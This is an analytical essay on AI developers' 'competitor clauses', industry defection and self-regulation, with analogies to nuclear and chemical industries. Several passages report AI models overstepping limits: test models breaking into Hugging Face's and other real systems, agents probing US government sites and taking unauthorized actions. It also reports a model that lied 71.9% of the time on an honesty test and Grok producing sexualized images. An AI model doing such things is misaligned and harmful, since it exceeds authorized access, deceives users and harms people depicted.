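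Uncertainty about rivals now keeps the requirements low, whereas it used to keep them high. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. If it has five close rivals and is independently 90% sure that each has strong safeguards, it can be only 59% sure that all five do, which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic would also be released from its commitment to match its rivals if four were careful and one was careless.

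The definition of "highly capable" determines when Anthropic's commitments to delay apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts a model as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount, the speed test wouldn't be met. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI to do research before either commitment took effect.

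In April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8 with the sentence intact, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on December 2. A promise to consider pausing is much weaker than a promise to pause, but the sentence makes clear that a careless rival doesn't oblige Anthropic to continue.

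The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without disclosing it. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must explain how the companies compare and what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

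### The case for depending on rivals

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Suppose a careful company has a three-month lead and pauses for six months to build better safeguards. If its closest rival doesn't pause, it will be three months behind that rival when the safeguards are ready.

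Safeguards take resources, which makes this more likely. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. A rival without such a system could use that computing power to build better models. A company may also be unable to build some safeguards alone. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

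A strict promise can also discourage honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a danger threshold would force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to admit it. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund, who at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, came to prefer an open retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The argument assumes that a careful company can't change its rivals' behavior, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first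 one. If a careful company can improve its rivals, lowering its safeguards does more harm than its own share of the risk suggests.

### What a company would need to know about its rival

GovAI's analysis came out four months before Anthropic's new policy, but most of it applies to any company that bases its safeguards on those of its rivals. Williams and colleagues argue that a company would have to establish three things before it could safely lower its safeguards.

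A company would need to know that the rival's model is dangerous enough to cross the threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it couldn't tell whether the model needed them. A company would know less about a rival's model, and the rival might have exaggerated the model's abilities to impress customers.

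A company would also need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't see all of them by using the model. Two companies can get the same protection from different methods. A company looking for a reason to cut costs may be too quick to conclude that a rival is careless.

Finally, it would need to know that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. This depends on the kind of harm.

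Suppose 100 people want to use AI to build a weapon, and a rival has released a model that would help them. If all 100 know about that model and can easily use it, another company's safeguards stop nobody. But if 30 of them have never heard of it or can't get it to work, the other company's safeguards still stop those 30. Attackers may also be able to do more with two unguarded models than with one, if the models are good at different things.

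The risk from accidents grows with the number of users. If a chatbot without safeguards gave dangerously bad health advice to one user in a million, a careless company with 10 million users would harm 10 people. That would be a weak reason for a careful company with 100 million users to drop its own safeguards, which would raise the total to 110.

The risk of losing control of an AI system can also add up. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. With ten such models, it would be about 9.6%. The risk could be higher if models that escaped human control helped each other.

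The case for a competitor clause depends heavily on how risky the rival's model is. Before the rival's lapse, the careful company reduced the total risk of disaster by 1 percentage point by keeping its own model safe. After the lapse, it still reduces the total by 0.99 points. Its care would achieve little only if the rival's model were almost certain to cause a disaster. If the rival's model had a 90% chance of causing one, for example, a 1% risk from the careful company's model would raise the total only to 90.1%.

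### How one defector could affect every company

Competitor clauses could let a single defector weaken safeguards across the industry. In the ten-firm chain, the firms stopped complying at different points, and a gap between those points could stop noncompliance from spreading. Companies with similar competitor clauses might all weaken their safeguards together, because one rival with a dangerous model and weak safeguards would meet the conditions of every clause. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could then fall rapidly unless a government stepped in.

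They also describe a slower decline, in which each company makes a small change that looks harmless on its own. In the example above, ten companies that each accepted an extra 1% risk would together create a risk of almost 10%.

A defector would have to be close to the frontier to have this effect. OpenAI's clause, for instance, doesn't apply to a careless company whose models lack dangerous abilities. The clauses reduce how much the industry's other members lose when one company defects, and the defector loses only its temporary advantage. Unlike a trigger strategy, they aren't meant to deter defection.

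Companies also have legal reasons not to use their clauses. A company that recognized a danger, guarded against it and then weakened the safeguard would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Courts in some places hold several companies liable for a harm even when any one of them could say that the others would have caused it anyway. The law is also unsettled on whether a company may justify weaker safeguards by comparing them with a competitor's. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies seems to allow this for security against theft when the competitor's model is openly available, but is less clear about other safeguards.

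### Whether the clauses followed a defector

The timing of the competitor clauses doesn't fit well with the idea that one company's defection caused the others to add them. If it had, we would expect the clauses to appear soon after the defection.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Exception for competitors with weaker safeguards |
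| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Following its protocols may depend on other companies |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | First frameworks, which compare risk with existing models or tools |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Conditions for lowering safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removes the February sentence but keeps milder wording |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Lower starting point and no implied promise to pause |

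Four companies published their wording in the same month, too close together for most of them to have copied each other. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the timing, but not why they all chose to compare themselves with other companies.

OpenAI may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, whose broader exception came six months earlier and rested on similar reasoning. Anthropic hadn't lowered its safeguards when it wrote the exception, so OpenAI would have been copying a clause rather than reacting to a breach, much as companies can learn an accounting trick from a rival's corrected accounts. Google DeepMind weakened its own clause five months after OpenAI added one, which is hard to explain as a race to the bottom.

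Anthropic's own account of its 2026 rewrite also points to shared pressure. It blamed the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that were very hard to meet alone, but it named no defecting rival. The policy said that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful developer paused while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", and Anthropic kept that sentence in July. A company's explanation of its own retreat deserves some suspicion, but this one is somewhat more believable because blaming a rival would have been an easier excuse.

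Anthropic seems to have acted on a defection it expected rather than one that had happened. The firms in the threshold models react only to defections they can see. If real companies react to defections they merely predict, standards can fall without any firm defecting first.

Anthropic's change could still have influenced others. Many companies modeled their frameworks on its policy, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, found that four companies had weakened their commitments to pause. That is consistent with the worry, but the four companies could also have responded separately to the same competition and politics. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know when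 each company decided and what its managers discussed beforehand.

In late 2026 the two companies with the most explicit clauses were becoming more cautious in some ways. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company was strengthening its monitoring and security because of a security incident involving its own models and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. Neither reason had to do with a rival's safeguards. In November Anthropic revealed that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

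Investors didn't seem to punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But rumors of a major breakthrough at the company had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

Anthropic still takes weaker precautions on its own than it wants all companies to adopt together. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, while Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

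## What did AI companies do when a rival broke or refused a commitment?

No AI company is known to have weakened a safeguard and cited a rival's breaking or refusing a commitment as the reason. From mid-2025 to late 2026, when a rival did either, companies usually kept their own commitments and often made new ones. But most of the new commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and the clearest changes in safeguards were at companies whose own models had caused trouble.

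### Meta and the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act binds every company that offers such models in Europe, and a company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

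On July 18 Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 European companies asked for a delay to the Act.

Meta paid no fine for refusing to sign the code. The Commission said that companies outside the code would have to prove their compliance in other ways and might get more requests for information. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $4.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue, for breaking the Act itself, whether or not a company has signed the code. The Commission couldn't impose these fines on model developers before August 2026.

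Before Meta refused, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had already announced that they would sign, so we can't use their decisions to judge Meta's influence. Three days after Meta's refusal, Anthropic announced that it would sign, and Google did the same 12 days after the refusal. Google complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, but it signed. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft also signed.

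Elon Musk's xAI was the only large company that partly followed Meta in refusing the code. On July 31 it signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Even if xAI was copying Meta, it still accepted the safety rules, which matter most here.

The other companies may have signed because proving compliance another way would have cost more. Suppose the code requires work that costs 4, but a company already does three-quarters of it under its own safety policy, so signing costs an extra 1. If proving compliance another way would cost 3, the company does better to sign regardless of what Meta does, just as an airline in the earlier example would keep screening bags at a price of 75. Mistral's behavior is consistent with this, since it signed the code even though it had signed the letter asking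 for a delay.

It is harder to say whether any company's safeguards improved, because most of the large signers had already published safety frameworks. The code also required signers to report to the EU on their riskiest models and on serious incidents, which makes a later breach easier to detect but doesn't itself make a model safer.

### xAI's late framework and its limit on lying

xAI was one of 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February. The draft it produced in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher wrote the article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises.

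Between the two versions, on July 9, 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety testing. The day before, its chatbot had posted messages praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Researchers at rival companies publicly objected. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least did some testing before release and published the results.

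The criticism did xAI little harm. In the same week, the US Defense Department awarded xAI, Anthropic and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each. In August, xAI published the fuller framework and a safety report on Grok 4. The criticism may have led xAI to publish them sooner, though it had promised the framework long before.

In its August framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts for its user than in one that only chats. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

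Rivals could be expected to copy this breach, because it was public, nobody punished it, and xAI released its product on time. Two rivals had similar lapses within six months.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having high ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. The company acknowledged its measures might not seem to meet that standard, but called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

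That same month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google is supposed to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, but it first pointed to its evaluations of the older model and then said that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

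OpenAI's defense resembled xAI's, since each company argued that its own rule didn't cover its product. But the similarity doesn't show that one learned from the other. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one. xAI had not yet published any limit to break. All three companies were hurrying to release products, which would explain the lapses without any copying.

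California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At the time of Gallagher's article, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour.

Even a small penalty can change what companies promise. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and without binding safeguards. A company that chooses its own rules can easily avoid breaking them by promising less, so punishing broken promises may lead to both fewer violations and weaker promises.

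### The sexualized images made with Grok

In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller companies committed to principles meant to stop their tools from producing sexual images of children, but xAI did not join them.

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

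Officials reacted far more strongly than they had to the missing safety report. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, followed by California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26. The British government promised to outlaw tools for creating fake nudes. In February, French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider investigation. The US government was less united. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

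xAI changed its safeguards within days. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying users, and on January 14 it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access.

No large rival is known to have loosened its rules on sexual images in response to Grok. But these companies had little reason to. They already banned such images, many of their customers are businesses and schools, and in many places the images are illegal. They would probably have kept their rules even if officials had ignored Grok.

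OpenAI twice postponed its plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotic writing, but the delays don't clearly show that the scandal made it more careful. It announced the plan in October 2025 and was due to launch it that December. The first postponement came before the scandal, and OpenAI explained the second, in March 2026, by saying that it had more important work to do. Rivals also had weaknesses. WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis.

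Google could have punished xAI, because it runs one of the two main phone app stores. Three US senators asked Google and Apple to remove X and Grok until X fixed the problem, but both companies left the apps up.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI is a doubtful example of a defector, because the break-in was an accident and the company hadn't announced that it would stop following a rule. But the New York Times later reported, based on company emails, that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had pushed for faster testing (summarized in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

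Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other companies first demanded information from OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated, but OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after its review. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

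OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, it said in August. According to its account, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, it used that time to tighten security in its research environments, try to break into them itself, and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

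OpenAI insisted that these measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It had also concluded that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Either reason could have been enough for a pause, and OpenAI would prefer the public to hear the second, which makes it look farsighted.

Anthropic gave the clearest response of any rival. After OpenAI's disclosure, it said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic could have let OpenAI take the blame alone. It may have looked for this evidence because OpenAI's breach led it to think such failures could happen at any company, in which case it became more careful by learning from a rival's failure. Or it may have expected the news to come out anyway and wanted to announce it first. Either way, Anthropic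 gave the public new information that somewhat damaged its own image.

A legal group and a law firm also filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach, arguing that the company can't excuse it by saying that its models acted on their own. Other developers have reason to follow the case, since a ruling against OpenAI could apply to them too. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in September that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A court could make an AI company pay a large sum for a safety failure, which had not happened in any of the episodes so far.

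### What the employees asked for

Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing that progress.

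The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, a vice president for safety at Google, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They said each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so even people who would like a slower pace keep going. This problem is much like the assurance game. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

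Suppose each of four companies would slow down if it were at least 75% confident that the other three would too. If each is only 50% confident, none of them slows down, even though all four are privately willing. A public statement by senior people at all four could raise their confidence above 75% without changing what anyone wants.

But the employees didn't commit their companies to anything, not even to slowing down if others did. The statement also isn't clearly a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, since it is about automated research and collecting more than a thousand signatures takes time.

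### Four AI leaders in nine hours

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, 2026. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

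In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the pace at which they improved their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Most of the plan depended on governments or on agreement between companies, but Anthropic committed to one step without waiting for anyone else. It would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

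The exchange is one of the few cases in which a company promised a particular safeguard because a rival had just promised it. It began with an offer from Amodei, not a defection, so the chain of thresholds ran in the helpful direction, toward more safety commitments.

Other pressures may have influenced the timing. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about AI's dangers. Members of Congress were pressing for action, midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. If so, the four were protecting themselves from a law, much as the chemical industry protected its reputation after Bhopal.

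Agreeing with an essay is easy, and a company that meant to keep racing would do it too. Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 is better evidence of sincerity, because the delay could cost the company a lot of money. Altman said the reason was that OpenAI had too much safety work to do. But the decision can't have been a reaction to Amodei's essay, since Altman had told Fortune about it the day before the essay was published.

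David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were a bid to shape regulation in their own favor.

OpenAI did stop some training less than two weeks later, but because of another problem with its own models. On September 25 it disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. It said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes this as the company's second halt in three months.

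### The Joint Commitment and the Paris Call

President Trump rejected a government slowdown that same week, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On September 29 he met the companies' leaders at the White House, and six companies signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google's parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the signatures and describes the text.

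The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and to make sure the models don't hack into systems. They agreed to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work. They also accepted outside evaluations and a board-level committee to review progress.

No one announced a way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start.

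The Joint Commitment did bring in two companies that had held back from earlier agreements. Meta had rejected the EU code, and xAI had signed only part of it and broken its own limit on lying. Both now accepted the same text as their rivals. The events of the summer may have made them more cautious, but the new agreement was also easier to accept. Meta had objected to the legal burden of the EU code, and the Joint Commitment carried none. The agreement also helped a president who opposed new laws argue that companies didn't need them. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation.

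An agreement this vague makes future defections hard to identify. Suppose one signer gives outside evaluators permanent desks and another invites them in for two days before each release. Both could say they had kept the agreement, and the first couldn't point to a clear breach by the second. Askell and colleagues warned of this problem in 2019.

Six weeks later, some of the same companies were asked to make a second promise, and Google and Meta did not make it. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common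 limits on risk.

Google and Meta faced no consequences for staying out, and no signer is known to have withdrawn because of them. But less than a month has passed, and the signers would gain little by leaving. The shared alerts may be the call's most useful provision, though they are less useful without Google and Meta. If five large companies each had one serious incident a year and only three shared theirs, each of those three would hear about two incidents at other companies instead of four. Two would still be worth having, so Google's refusal gives signers no reason to stop sharing.

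Hassabis had called Amodei's plan the right direction in September, so opposition to a slower pace among Google's leaders can't fully explain the company's absence. Google may have objected to the text or preferred the American agreement it had already signed. Meta's refusal is consistent with its earlier refusal in Europe.

### Who delayed a model

Two companies announced delays in the months after the breach. The table gives the reasons they stated themselves.

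| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Higher standards as its models became more capable |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Additional safeguards needed |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
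| November 30 | Anthropic | Main training of its next model, from November to January | Time to improve security and alignment |

According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks and the company was worried about how often it did things nobody had authorized. OpenAI announced the delay the day before the White House meeting, when looking responsible was especially useful. Still, it gave up more by keeping a finished product off the market than it would have by signing a statement.

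Anthropic's delay is the only one listed that the company's own safety incidents don't readily explain. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports the new dates and says that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. This changes what the company does and is harder to reverse overnight than a promise.

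Anthropic may have acted more because of its own supporters than because of its rivals. Nolan points out that AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies, were increasingly criticizing it. Anthropic had called for a slower pace in September and, as Sacks had said, would have looked insincere if it had carried on as before.

Anthropic hopes that other companies will copy its decision to delay its next Claude model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any will, and it is too early to know. OpenAI published a proposal for shared safety standards, in *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Anthropic announced the delay. Altman and Brockman can hardly have written it in response so quickly. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not known to have announced a comparable delay.

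### Whether releases slowed

Releases didn't slow in the autumn of 2026. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, about seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1.

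The models also kept improving quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, up from the previous record of 169. At the average pace since September 2024, that gain would have taken about four months.

These figures are a poor test of the September promises, however, because companies had probably begun work on many of the autumn's models before making those promises. If Anthropic needs five months to train and test its next model and starts in early January instead of mid-November, it would release the model in June instead of April, and nobody outside the company would notice a gap until spring. A company could also delay its largest model and release smaller updates in the meantime, so that the number of releases would never fall.

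The September calls did not produce an immediate slowdown across the industry. Each company that held something back decided to do so on its own, and the others kept releasing models.

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so the absence of one is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI hasn't lowered a safeguard under it. But companies that judge their models by comparison with what is already available could have used a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards without telling anyone.

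OpenAI may have had an early chance to use the clause. On July 17, 2025, eight days after xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as its first model with high ability in biology. OpenAI switched on its stronger safeguards rather than looking into whether Grok 4 was as dangerous and less protected. xAI published its report in August. Grok 4 had beaten human experts on several biology tests, but xAI also described filters against dangerous requests, so it is doubtful that the clause's conditions were ever met.

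The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests why a company that wants more freedom might still not use its exception clause. To use the clause, OpenAI would have had to gather evidence about a rival and defend the change in public. It didn't have to do either to argue that its rule was ambiguous, and a company under pressure will usually find it easier to reinterpret a promise this way than to invoke an exception.

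Anthropic came closest to blaming its rivals in February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause. According to Gallagher, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". But Kaplan didn't name a rival or a breach, and Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than using the exception already in it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for the change. He said the old version had put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think it had given in.

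The reasoning behind the clauses has lasted longer than the calls for a slower pace. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. With a six-month lead, the American companies could together spend up to six months on extra safety work. If a Chinese developer cut the lead to two months, they could spend only two, even if every American company had kept its promises.

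## Can the compliant firms discipline a defector themselves?

Compliant firms can discipline a defector through an industry body if losing the body's approval would hurt the defector more than complying. American nuclear operators and stockbrokers have such bodies, and the threat is serious in both industries because a government decides who may do business. Chemical companies set up a safety program without such a threat, and heavier polluters were more likely to join it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body for AI, but it isn't yet clear what a company would lose by ignoring it.

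### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees (1994) tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title describes an extreme case of collective reputation, since the utilities feared that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

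INPO regularly sends a team to inspect each plant and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. Some of the inspectors work for other utilities, so they know from experience how a control room should run. Every utility pays for the inspections through its dues. This helps with second-order free riding, because no utility has to take on the burden of confronting another alone.

INPO kept the grades from the public but showed them to the utilities' chief executives. Rees describes an annual private meeting at which INPO's president showed each company's results to all the others. An executive with a bad grade had to sit among people whose businesses his plant was endangering. A bad grade could also cost a utility money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer required INPO membership and considered the inspection results when setting premiums.

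This pressure wasn't enough at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but the company's managers hadn't fixed the problems. On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO had its greatest influence after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent a letter to the company that harshly criticized the company's senior management and recovery plans. The letter became public, and within months the company's president and its chief executive had both left. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

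INPO had made similar criticisms before the shutdown, when the company could ignore them and keep selling electricity. Afterward, the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, and it was unlikely to get it while the industry's own inspectors were saying that its managers weren't up to the job. The NRC also benefited from INPO's help, because it could close a plant but experienced operators were better placed to explain why the company's leadership was at fault.

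The average American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

### Why Responsible Care attracted polluters

The chemical industry's trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, the program it introduced after the Bhopal disaster. The association could in principle expel a company that ignored the program's codes, but it isn't known to have done so in the program's first decade.

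King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

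Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After the program began, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their industries, though their pollution didn't necessarily rise. The companies that joined may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, so the slower improvement doesn't prove that joining made them worse.

An example shows why a program without sanctions attracts poor performers. Suppose membership costs 1, and the program's logo is worth 2 to a clean company and 4 to a dirty one, which has a greater need to reassure its neighbors. Following the codes would cost the clean company only 0.5, because it already does most of what they require, but would cost the dirty company 6.

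If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, ignore the codes and gain 3, while the clean company follows them and gains 0.5. When the public notices that some members are dirty, the logo might lose half its value. The dirty company would still gain 1 from membership, but the clean company would lose 0.5 and leave. If the association reliably expelled companies that ignored the codes, the dirty company would have to spend 7 to keep a logo worth 4, and it would stay out.

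*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared the programs of four trade associations and found some support for this. The forest products industry's program, which had expelled members for not complying, avoided attracting heavier polluters.

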